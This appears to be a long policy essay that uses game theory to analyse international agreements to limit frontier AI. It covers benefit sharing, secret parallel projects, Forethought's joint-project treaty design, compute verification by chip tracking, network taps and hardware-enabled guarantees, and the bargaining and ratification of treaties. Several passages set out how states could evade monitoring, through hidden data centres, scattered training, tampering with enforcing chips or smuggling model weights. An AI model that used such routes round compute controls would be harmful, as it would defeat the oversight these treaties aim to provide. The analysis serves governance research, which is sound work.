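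Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. By Stafford and Trager's logic, access and profits are both forms of compensation. A country that uses the leader's systems over the internet benefits from them but doesn't learn how to build them, and the leader can cut off access once it no longer fears a race. Sharing resources such as chips might preserve the follower's bargaining power because the follower could use them to build its own systems, which is also why sharing them would worry the leader.

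The model leaves out the risk that shared knowledge may also have military uses. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) examine transfers of such dual-use technology between a leader and a follower when both can also spend on arms. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even joint safety research can advance dangerous capabilities or reveal sensitive information, and that the degree of risk depends on the research area. Sharing technology could also be worse than sharing nothing if it let the follower catch up with the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a companion model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up.

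### When one side can hide its research

So far, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two extensions, one for each side.

In the first, the follower can do research in secret while still accepting gifts. It can't make much use of a discovery without revealing it, so it leaves its discoveries unused until it decides to race openly. The leader has no inspectors and learns of the secret research only if that research causes an accident.

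A follower that runs a secret programme is more likely to reach the breakthrough first than it would be in an open race, because the leader's gifts of knowledge stop it from falling further behind. In the main example, a follower that starts two discoveries behind and never has an accident that exposes its programme would win about 36% of the time, compared with 24% in an open race. But it has to pay for research that yields nothing until it wins or comes into the open, while an honest follower receives knowledge for free. Stafford and Trager find that secret research isn't worthwhile when the breakthrough is probably many rounds away, or when accidents are likely or very harmful. In other cases it is worthwhile, and a leader that foresees this never offers the deal.

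In the second extension, the follower can't see when the leader makes a discovery, so it can't insist on a gift for each one. The leader instead promises one gift every few rounds. This schedule can fail even if the leader is honest. Suppose the leader starts two discoveries ahead, has a 40% chance of a discovery in each round, and owes a gift every second round. It has a 5% chance of discovering nothing in the first six rounds, in which case it has nothing left to give when the third gift is due. The follower can't distinguish bad luck from cheating, so the deal ends, much as weak demand starts a price war in Green and Porter's model of a cartel. The agreement can still be an equilibrium if discoveries are neither too frequent nor too rare, their benefits are moderate, and each one is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

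These are demanding tests, because one side cannot monitor the other at all. But each extension hides only one side's behaviour, while two rival governments would both have doubts about each other. A follower that suspected the leader of holding back gifts would have more reason to start a secret programme, and neither extension includes that reaction. Stafford and Trager accept that in practice a deal would often need some ability to detect large-scale cheating.

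### A secret project beside the joint one

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats a joint project as one way to exit a limit on development. The members would resume development together, while the original restrictions would still bind everyone else. A member that wants sole control must then overtake a well-funded team that is still making progress, whereas a country that cheats on a pause only has to overtake a rival that has stopped development.

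The running example extends to this case with one more number, which is invented for illustration and comes from no published model. Suppose that a member's hidden project overtakes the joint one with probability y = 0.3. If it succeeds, the member gets T. If it fails and nobody notices, the member still has its share of the joint project and gets C. If the others find it in time, the joint project breaks up and everyone races, for a payoff of R. An undetected hidden project is then worth 0.3 × 3.2 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 2.71 on average, only 0.21 more than honesty. Complying pays at least as much when

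d ≥ y(T − C)/(y(T − C) + C − R) = 0.21/1.71,

or about 12%, compared with 32% for a pause.

This advantage shrinks as members learn from the joint project which methods work and which expensive experiments to skip, because the hidden project's chance of overtaking then rises:

| Chance that the hidden project overtakes | Detection needed if the project costs nothing | Detection needed if a failed project wastes 0.6 |
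|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | None |
| 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 70% | 25% | 17% |
| 90% | 30% | 28% |

The last column adds a cost that the simple version ignores. In the running example, developing AI costs a country 0.6 more than pausing. If a member loses that amount when its hidden project fails, the project is worth starting only if its chance of overtaking exceeds 46%. A joint project could therefore need hardly any monitoring for some time and then need much more, even if the members' goals stay the same.

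Know-how also weakens the punishment for cheating, because a member that has been preparing alone enters the race with a head start when the joint project breaks up. If that member could expect 60% of the control instead of half, racing would be worth 1.24 to it instead of 1.0. If it also had a 90% chance of overtaking, deterring it would take a 33% chance of detection, slightly more than a pause requires.

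The value of C is less certain for a joint project than for a pause, because a joint project still builds the dangerous system. Suppose it carries the 20% risk that Gan assigns to one country developing alone, and the two members split the development cost of 0.8. C is then 2.0, and at y = 0.3 the detection needed rises from 12% to 26%. But a hidden second project would add to the danger. If two projects together were as risky as a two-sided race, overtaking would be worth at most 2.2 and the detection needed would fall to about 6%. Whether a joint project is easier to police than a pause therefore depends mostly on how dangerous a second project would be, on which the race models already differ.

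Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem with shared plants. The IAEA expert group report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) lists several risks, including secret parallel programmes, the spread of sensitive technology, and a host country that expels the foreign staff and runs the plant alone. The report contrasts two European uranium-enrichment companies. Urenco's three member countries operate the technology together, under close supervision of technology and staff. EURODIF enriched uranium only in France and gave its partners the product, which limited what they could learn. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Pakistan's weapons programme drew partly on technology stolen from Urenco.

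An AI project modelled on EURODIF would let members use the finished system without seeing how it works. That would keep a partner's chance of overtaking low. But the host country would acquire all the know-how, and partners who can't examine the system can't check whether the host has trained it to favour its own interests.

### Forethought's design

The most detailed proposal for such a project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation set up to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later but would not be a founder, because the author assumes that the United States would not accept it as one.

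The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone and nobody could outvote it. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a system or release its weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the system), would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders for these decisions. Members would stop frontier training outside the project. Any other run above 10^27 operations would need the project's approval, with oversight to check that the new system could not automate much of AI research.

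Several provisions guard against an American takeover. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that disable the project's data centres. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to unlock them.

These measures protect the machines and the finished system better than they protect the knowledge of how to build it. Forethought proposes hiring one or more companies to do the work, and its three examples, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are all American or American-owned. Their staff would know how to train the system again, and neither a divided key nor a switch can remove that knowledge. The United States would therefore be the member best placed to run a hidden parallel project, and it is also the member that the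 safeguards are chiefly meant to restrain.

The size of the joint project, by contrast, discourages cheating. Forethought proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, which a hidden project would struggle to match. This protection lasts only while progress depends on scale. In the most extreme case the proposal considers, algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A training run just under the limit could then do what had taken 10^32 operations a year earlier. The draft treaty lets the joint project revise the limit, but in this case the project would have to do so within weeks.

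A founder might also use the switches by mistake or to extract a concession. If any founder could use them alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so for one of these reasons, the project would face a 9% chance of a shutdown every year. The author doubts that the United States would accept the switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, suggests in a footnote that each founder could instead own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This would limit the damage from a mistaken shutdown, but it would also make a justified one less effective.

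### What outsiders get

Forethought divides countries outside the project into two groups. A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to exceed the training limit without permission and has not attacked members. It would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's systems, trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Every other country would lose all AI-related trade.

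This matters a great deal if China stays outside, because the project would then have to deter a secret Chinese programme as well as a secret American one. Suppose that good standing is worth O to an outsider, that its hidden project would overtake with probability 0.3, and that being caught leads to a race worth 1.0. The condition for a member then applies to the outsider, with O in place of C:

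| Value of good standing (O) | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 26% |
| 2.5 | 12% |

If a country outside the project is offered barely more than it would get from a race, it has little to lose by cheating, so a less generous offer requires much better monitoring. Such a country is also likely to be harder to inspect than a partner.

The more serious weakness is that the profits and access that come with good standing are a form of payment. They don't help an outsider keep up, so as the project advances, the outsider becomes less able to resume racing and the members have less reason to keep their promises. Stafford and Trager's argument against payments applies almost unchanged. Forethought's draft would guarantee outsiders a small amount of equity, but they couldn't enforce this against a project that controlled superintelligence.

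Allies have more bargaining power than rivals do, because some of them make equipment that the United States needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that allies shut out of an American project could try to form a joint project without it, and that withholding their resources would slow the American one relative to China. It also notes that such a project would face problems that weaken the threat. On this view, Forethought's plan to make the chip-equipment countries founders is sensible, but it relies mostly on trade pressure for the hardest case, a rival with its own frontier programme. The plan's author presents it tentatively and has since grown more hesitant, partly because they now think it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of making AI systems safe.

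### Does a shared pool make cooperation pay by itself?

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues for the stronger claim that cooperation can benefit developers more than defection, because shared safety work becomes more valuable as more developers take part. A theorem in the paper gives conditions for an equilibrium in which every developer cooperates and shares all its information in every period.

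Two of the three conditions are

β > γ + ξ/μ and ξ ≥ λα/δ.

Here β is how fast sharing adds to a common pool of knowledge, μ is the value of the pool, γ is the boost sharing gives a developer's own progress, and ξ is the harm from rivals' capabilities. The product λα is the private gain from a developer's own progress, and δ is the discount factor. The third condition limits the cost of verification. The proof sets the payoffs at μβ for cooperating, λα for defecting, and ξ for being punished.

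Multiplying the first condition by μ shows that μβ is larger than ξ. Because δ is below 1, the second condition makes ξ larger than λα. So μβ is larger than λα, which means that cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting in the same period, even without the threat of punishment. For example, μ = 1, β = 1.5, γ = 0.1, ξ = 1.2, λα = 1 and δ = 0.9 satisfy both conditions. The payoff is then 1.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for defecting and 1.2 for being punished. Being punished has a higher payoff than defecting because the proof counts a security loss as a positive payoff.

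The full model has a similar problem, because its assumptions produce almost the whole result. A developer that shares speeds up its own progress, enlarges the pool and earns a small bonus. It loses nothing by sharing and doesn't make any rival more capable, although governments keep such work secret mainly for fear of helping a rival. Every developer would therefore share regardless of what the others did. The separate choice between "cooperate" and "defect" isn't in the payoff formula, so a developer can't gain by defecting. The proof also relies on a theorem for perfect monitoring, but the model assumes that an audit catches a defector only 80% of the time.

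Young also proposes that developers register each large training run in advance through cryptographic commitments, that core members share their model weights, and that automatic sanctions cut off a violator within 72 hours of verified cheating. The threat of losing access could deter cheating, but the payoff formula doesn't include that threat. Under the formula, developers that share nothing still get nearly all the benefit of the pool. In the running example, the pool alone would remove the temptation only if it raised C from 2.5 to at least 3.2 without raising T. Sharing weights would probably raise T as well, because a member that copied the latest weights before being expelled would keep them.

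## What can inspectors detect, and what does admitting them cost?

Young assumes that audits catch 80% of defectors, and the running example needs a detection chance of at least 32%, but neither figure comes from real inspections of AI. The detection rate inspectors could achieve depends on what they can observe, and a government that shows them more also reveals more secrets.

Most proposals start with computer chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. Chips are also physical objects that few factories can make, whereas people can carry algorithms in their heads.

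### What each method observes

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the verification options for two governments with ample means to cheat. The table combines its estimates with later reports, discussed below.

| Method | What it observes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | Number and location of declared chips | Ready, given access |
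| Satellite images | Construction of large sites | In use |
| Intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers | Purchases, plans and intentions | In use |
| Records of computing work, with samples re-run | What declared chips were doing | Pilot stage |
| Chips that report their location | Rough position of each chip | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Chips with a built-in guarantee processor | What a chip does, or may do | Needs development |

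Inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Satellite images offer a partial check, though they don't show what the chips are computing. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists found that company announcements did not always match the activity visible on the ground.

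People can reveal activity that cameras miss, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. But inspectors can't control when an insider will come forward. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

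Records of computing work come closest to showing whether a declared data centre is breaking a limit. The operator logs what every chip did, inspectors re-run a sample to check the log, and the operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart see the need to re-run the work on computers that both sides trust with their secrets as a serious obstacle.

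In a working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a way around this. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic between machines. The operator keeps the copy, and the inspector receives only a cryptographic fingerprint, which hides the contents but would expose any later change to them. The inspector then picks records at random, and the operator must load the originals onto computers in a sealed room. Those computers re-run the work and release only an answer in an agreed format.

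Random sampling suits this task because a large violation leaves many traces. If inspectors re-run one job in every 100,000, a forbidden project that leaves 40,000 records has a 33% chance of appearing in the sample, and one that leaves 400,000 has a 98% chance. So a 32% chance of detection looks easy to reach inside a monitored building, if the devices record everything and inspectors can tell forbidden work from permitted work.

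The equipment is at an early stage. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that checks on data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia chips. According to *Fides*, an open-source prototype of such a tap, Amodo graded the engineering tasks this approach requires and found only four active, six not started and seven not on track.

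No one knows the false alarm rate either. A fingerprint might fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. Cankaya points out that if inspectors excuse every mismatch, a cheat can blame malfunctions, but an agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as a violation. The draft therefore calls for advance testing to learn what ordinary errors look like, and for an agreed series of deeper investigations that always ends in a finding of error or malice. The critique *What Plan A Cannot Verify* likewise identifies people's conduct, rather than the technology, as the weakest link.

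### How much could a country hide?

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is the most detailed attempt to turn these methods into treaty terms. The two governments would trace existing chips through the customer records of Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC, and through the heavy power use of large sites. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each side could send auditors. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, though its writer has recommended grants to organisations that are building it.

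Each government would regulate its own companies while the other checked the results. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that companies would also have to publish how they train their systems, though customers' conversations would stay private. If the deal collapsed, the chips installed since it began would be destroyed, so that neither side could race faster than before. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where a rival could destroy the buildings without starting a world war.

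A discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives the plan's main estimate of how much computing power China would hide. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, that both sides act competently, and that the United States never obtains unambiguous evidence. Under those assumptions, there is an 80% chance that China would secretly hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. One reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip), and a reply says this does not account for detection. The figures come from a model of covert projects that the group calls its current best guess, and its members' intuitions differed while they were building it.

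Chip smuggling provides some evidence about what can be detected. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* cites a US indictment over $2.5 billion of diverted Nvidia chips, and reporting that a Singaporean cloud company had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Large-scale diversion is therefore possible even when the United States is trying to prevent it. But these are only the cases that were discovered, and Epoch AI has to estimate the rest by simulation. The known cases also happened without declarations or inspectors in China, so they are a poor guide to what a country could hide under a treaty.

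A small hidden project has to survive for nearly 12 years in the earlier calculation from Gan's equations. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader suggested that most chips break after about five years of use. If so, the project would run out of hardware before it finished unless it kept smuggling in replacements, which would give monitors more chances to find it.

The same reader thought espionage was more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project. This is a guess, but even much weaker intelligence would be enough against a slow project. Monitors with a 4% chance of finding a project each year have a 32% chance of finding it within ten years. If the project needs only one year, they would need a 32% chance in that year to do as well.

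Monitoring might be harder if governments went further and destroyed most of the world's chips and chip factories. Kokotajlo replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A, where lawful computing power keeps growing, but might give a considerable one in a world that had given up that computing power. The ban on new chips that Forethought favours would have a similar drawback, because it would increase the advantage each hidden chip gives.

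### Better algorithms and scattered chips

All of these estimates assume that a dangerous project needs many chips. Suppose a hidden site has 1% of the chips that a frontier training run needs today. The site could match that run after just over four years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or after two years if they became ten times as efficient each year. A treaty limit stated in computing power would have to fall as fast as efficiency rose, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites.

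Spreading training over many sites also weakens monitoring. Engineers used to need thousands of chips in one building because the chips exchange huge amounts of data while a system learns. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reports that Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo method reaches similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth, for models with billions of parameters. A country could then train one system on computers at many sites, none of which looks important. Scher and Thiergart expect lawful developers to keep using a few large data centres, but a cheat would accept the inconvenience of many small ones. They think inspectors may have to monitor sites with about 5,000 chips or fewer.

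One of the more promising defences is to limit the data that can leave each group of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside. The link could carry written answers to customers, but not what the chips learn in training. At 5 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a system with a trillion parameters would take about 56 hours at one byte per parameter. If the hundredfold saving also worked at that size, the update would take 33 minutes, and the research that makes scattered training possible would also weaken this defence.

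Plan A would let computing power grow while holding back algorithmic progress, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but can't copy chips. This is in tension with the rule that companies publish their methods. The AI Futures Project expects publication to reduce the incentive to invent, because rivals would share the benefit. A reader who had interviewed a member of the project said the member conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. Another reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold, because a lenient agency might approve a small improvement that everyone else then copied. He was more confident that governments could control factories.

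Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose banning the troublesome research itself, including work that makes the agreement harder to verify, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that new methods could weaken it. Counting chips would not be enough to enforce a research ban, because a few people with modest computers can test an idea, so inspectors would rely more on whistleblowers.

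### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

The figures that go into the models differ greatly in quality:

| Input | What supports it |
|---|---|
| How far Chinese systems trail American ones | Measured: seven months on average since 2023 |
| Share of chips a country could hide | Smuggling cases, sales records and a contested model |
| Detection inside a monitored data centre | Sound sampling arithmetic, but no test against a determined cheat |
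| Time a follower needs to overtake a paused leader | Expert judgement |
| Detection of a hidden site | Guesses |
| False alarm rate | Nothing yet |
| Price of monitoring equipment | Planners' estimates |
| The payoffs T, C, R and S | Nothing; they are illustrations |

In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring determines how long an agreement can last. The least monitoring that deters cheating costs each country about 0.86, more than half of the 1.5 that it gains from the agreement. Kokotajlo's estimates are far lower. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Coe and Vaynman leave the inspectors' budget out of their model because they consider it usually negligible beside the cost of arming. If they are right, Gan's figure is much too high for equipment and salaries, and it makes more sense as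 a stand-in for the secrets that a country exposes when it lets inspectors in.

### When inspectors learn too much

Those secrets are central to Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why states so rarely agree to limit arms. In their model, states A and B divide a stake worth 1 in every round. B can pay k to arm in secret, and each attempt succeeds with probability λ. A can respond with war, sanctions or an arms race. Under an agreement, A gives B a larger share of the stake while B appears to comply.

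The first condition is a transparency requirement, which makes cheating unprofitable for B:

δ[λ + d(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(N − V) − k.

Here δ is the discount factor and d is the chance that monitors detect an attempt in a given round. G is what the two sides save by having an agreement, N is what B could expect from a conflict once it was armed, and V is what B gets if A punishes it. The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

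The second is a security requirement, which stops A from exploiting what its inspectors have learned:

δ[1/(1 − δ) − W] ≥ δ[λN + (1 − λ)V₀] − k.

W is what A could expect to get from a conflict while B is open to inspection, and V₀ is what B gets without an agreement. The left side is the most A can leave to B and still prefer peace. The right side is what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. As inspectors learn more about B's weaknesses, W rises and less remains for B.

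Suppose δ is 0.9, so the whole stake is worth 10 over time. Without inspections, a conflict would be worth 7.5 to A and 2 to B, and an agreement would save the remaining 0.5. If B were armed, it could expect 6. Each attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success. If inspections reveal nothing of military use, monitors need a 53% chance of detecting an attempt in each round. The security requirement holds as long as W is no more than about 7.71, so inspectors can give A an advantage of at most 0.21 without violating it.

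Suppose that A's spies alone would detect 30% of attempts, and that every further ten percentage points of detection shift 0.05 of the value of a conflict from B to A. A detection rate of 56% then deters B without tempting A to attack. If ten points shift 0.1 instead, deterring B requires a 60% detection rate, which gives A an advantage of 0.30. Any level of inspection that deters B then also tempts A to attack, so no level works.

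In the model, if inspections carry no military risk, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the other side can respond. With perfect monitoring, A would learn at once that B was arming and would be in the same position as if there had been no agreement. This contradicts Aschenbrenner's claim that easy breakout makes AI arms control unstable. But the result applies less well to a pause. After a leader has stopped work for a year, its rival may have caught up and restarting takes time, so the leader is not in the position it would have held without the agreement.

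Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations:

- **Iraq.** Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow his government. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war.
- **The years between the world wars.** Britain feared that inspections would reveal how weak its forces were, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage.
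- **The Cold War.** Most agreements limited weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. SALT I, on strategic missiles, became possible as that ability improved. The INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, allowed inspections once both sides thought the risk to other secrets was mild.

These arms races make up about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the theory covers a large part of the historical record. The evidence is weaker on what decided the outcomes, because governments that dislike an agreement for other reasons can always cite espionage, and earlier scholars thought domestic politics was the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic critics have influence only because governments refuse the inspections that would satisfy those critics. They also show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

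### Model weights and military data centres

The trade-off is more severe when inspectors must look closely and other secrets are nearby. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing nuclear bomb material, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could take them into many military bases. Large AI training runs resemble the first case and small projects resemble the second. Better algorithms and scattered training therefore make cheating harder to find and inspections more likely to expose other secrets.

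A commercial data centre may contain few military secrets, but it contains model weights. A follower that stole the leader's weights would catch up immediately. In Gan's model, a pause fails sooner when the parties are equal, so inspections that leaked the weights could shorten the agreement.

Model weights are much easier to protect from theft than training methods because they take up far more data. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter system would take about 250 years to send over a link that carried 1,000 bits a second. A training method that fitted into 100 kilobytes of text would take 13 minutes over the same link. Plan A avoids this problem by making the methods public, which leaves less for inspectors to steal but also lets hidden projects copy the methods.

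Military data centres are harder to inspect. Harack expects severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of AI in weapons and other mobile devices in sensitive settings. A treaty could exempt military sites, but they might then hold more chips than a country could hide. An exemption covering 5% of the world's AI chips would be more than three times the top of Plan A's range for secret diversion.

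Inspectors could instead check only a few physical facts about a military site, such as the number of chips and the capacity of its outside connections. Checking the bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart describe requires physical access but not access to the code. This check would not show what the military was using its AI for, so it suits a limit on training better than a limit on use. Inspectors would still learn the site's location and size, which an attacker would want to know.

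### Should the chips report violations or prevent them?

Hardware attached to the chips could do some of this work instead of inspectors. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed secure processor attached to an AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. In a verifying version, the processor reports what the chip has done, so a government could still break the limit, but others would know. An enforcing version blocks forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

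Verifying chips and enforcing chips differ most after a country defects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* stresses that verifying chips leave the wronged country free to respond at once. Enforcing chips restrict both sides, so if one country gets around its locks, its rival stays restricted until someone unlocks the rival's chips. In the running example, a rival that cannot unlock its chips within the response window gets 0.6 instead of 1.0, and the defector gets the full 3.2 even if monitors catch it on the first day.

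Chips that enforce an agreement can therefore deter tampering only if it is likely enough to fail and failed attempts are detected. Suppose a failed attempt disables the chips, reveals the plot and leads to a race. Complying is then better as long as tampering succeeds no more than 68% of the time. But if a failed attempt has no consequences and nobody notices it, the cheating party keeps its payoff of 2.5 and can try again, so any chance of success makes tampering worthwhile.

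The main advantage of enforcing systems is that they can keep violations small. A government that cheats under a verifying system can use every chip it owns, but under an enforcing system it can use only the chips it has managed to unlock. If those chips are too few to give it a payoff above 2.5, it has no reason to cheat, even if nobody is watching. Enforcement is therefore more stable against small violations, though verification copes better with a large one.

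The flexHEG proposal tries to combine these strengths by making rule updates expire, after which chips fall back on a baseline set of rules. A permissive baseline lets a wronged country free its chips by allowing the current rules to lapse, but a country that wants to race can do the same. Neither can leave quickly if the baseline is strict.

Both versions also require countries to trust the chips themselves. The proposal suggests thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. If the tests always recognise a compromised device, there is a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 32% chance for a batch of about 390. That might deter a country that needed thousands of compromised chips for a training run, but it would hardly deter one that wanted to smuggle out a finished model. Smuggling may take only one compromised device, which would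 have a 0.1% chance of being caught at this stage.

A hidden flaw might make either kind of chip produce false reports or leak secrets, but it is more dangerous in an enforcing chip because it might also let one bloc shut down the other's computers. One suggested remedy is to pass everything through two processors, one made by each bloc, and to lock the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly permit forbidden work on its own, but either could build its processor to produce a different output on command, and so switch off its rival's AI in a crisis.

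## What do the models leave out of real negotiations?

The models so far cover whether two governments would keep a treaty they have already agreed on. Real governments must also agree on one of many possible treaties, get it accepted at home, and hold companies and later leaders to it.

### Bargaining over the terms

A pause could start now or after the follower has caught up, and it could cover military data centres or exempt them. Two governments might prefer any of these versions to a race and still disagree about which to adopt. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in nearly every attempt at cooperation, states first bargain over the deal and then face the problem of enforcing it. Their expectations about enforcement affect how hard they bargain.

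In the model, only two deals are possible, and each state prefers a different one. Both hold out until one gives in, and both are worse off while they have no agreement. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a violation stays hidden for a time Δ, after which both defect forever.

Suppose that, in the running example, the favoured country would get H = 2.8 a year and the other L = 2.2, while having no agreement gives each R = 1.0. With a yearly discount rate of r, the country with the worse deal keeps it if

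rΔ ≤ ln((T − R)/(T − L)).

If neither side gives in at once, the average delay before they agree is

(H − L)/(2r(L − R)).

| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection lag the deal can survive | Average delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.8 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 7.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 10 months |

Governments that care more about the future find an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach, because they have more reason to hold out for better terms that would benefit them for longer. An unequal deal is harder to enforce than an equal one. At a 10% discount rate, an equal split of 2.5 each could survive a lag of 11.5 years. The lag can be this long because no party in the model ever gains a decisive lead.

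AI differs from most subjects of negotiation because countries keep racing to develop it during the talks. If AGI had a 20% chance of arriving each year and would end the game, a 10% discount rate would in effect become 30%. The governments would settle sooner, but there would still be a 14% chance that AGI arrived before they reached an agreement, assuming that an agreement did not affect its timing.

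Real negotiators can usually propose a compromise, but the model doesn't allow it. If both sides knew everything about each other, they would probably settle at once. When neither knows how badly the other needs a deal, delay can persist because each side can hold out to prove that it can withstand deadlock. In Fearon's version of this case, the better deal is worth 1 more per year and each state loses between 1 and 2 from deadlock. With a 10% discount rate, a state that loses 1.9 gives in after about six months, one that loses 1.5 after four years, and one that loses 1.1 after 17 years.

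Fearon finds this reasoning in a June 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. An American official who expected China to run short of chips could make the same case for waiting.

The model also implies that treaties on record are a biased sample. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable will not bargain seriously, or will sign something vague. The United States and the Soviet Union spent six years negotiating a complete nuclear test ban but disagreed over inspections. In 1963 they settled for a ban that excluded underground tests, because each country could detect all other tests on its own.

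### Ratification and changes of government

Governments in the models can deliver whatever they promise. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes leaders who play two games at once, one with foreign negotiators and one with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home who must accept the result. A country's "win-set" is the set of deals these domestic groups would approve, and a treaty must lie in both countries' win-sets.

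Suppose two countries are dividing a total of 5.0, and each country's domestic groups would accept any deal worth at least 2.0 to them. Country A can then get between 2.0 and 3.0. If A's legislature insists on at least 2.4, that rules out the worst deals for A and strengthens its negotiator's position, but if it insists on 3.1, no deal is possible. President Carter used this kind of pressure in the Panama Canal talks when he warned Panama's leader that further concessions could keep the Senate from ratifying the treaty.

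Disagreement at home can also make a treaty easier to pass. If 45% of voters accept only treaty X, 45% accept only treaty Y, and 10% accept either, each treaty can win 55% of the vote. If 90% accept only X, Y can win at most 10%.

Putnam distinguishes cheating from involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep a promise but cannot win approval for it at home. The other side has to consider both risks. In the stag-hunt version of the running example, where T = 2.0, a country should comply if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If it is 80% sure that the rival's president is sincere but only 50% sure that the legislature will go along, its overall confidence is 40%, so it races even though it thinks the president is probably sincere.

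According to an old argument, only a leader with a reputation for toughness can win support at home for a deal with a rival country, as Richard Nixon did when he opened relations with China. *The Ratification Premium* combines a formal model with historical cases and finds that dovish presidents can also win this support by bargaining with other members of the elite.

A later government may also abandon the agreement, and this risk matters most when monitoring is weak. Fearon treats unstable government as one reason for states to discount the future. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9 and each yearly round carries a chance g that a new government abandons the agreement. With permanent retaliation, and if each side always sees what the other did, complying is better than defecting in the running example as long as g is below about 65%. If monitors find only 10% of one-year violations, g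 must be below about 8%. A country that votes every four years, with an even chance each time of electing opponents of the agreement, has a g of about 16%, which is below the first limit but above the second.

### Companies and other countries

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their AI companies. Chatham House, a London policy institute, doubts that they can, because governments lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to examine companies' models independently. So a company could break a pause that its government was trying to keep, and a foreign inspector might be unable to tell whose decision it was.

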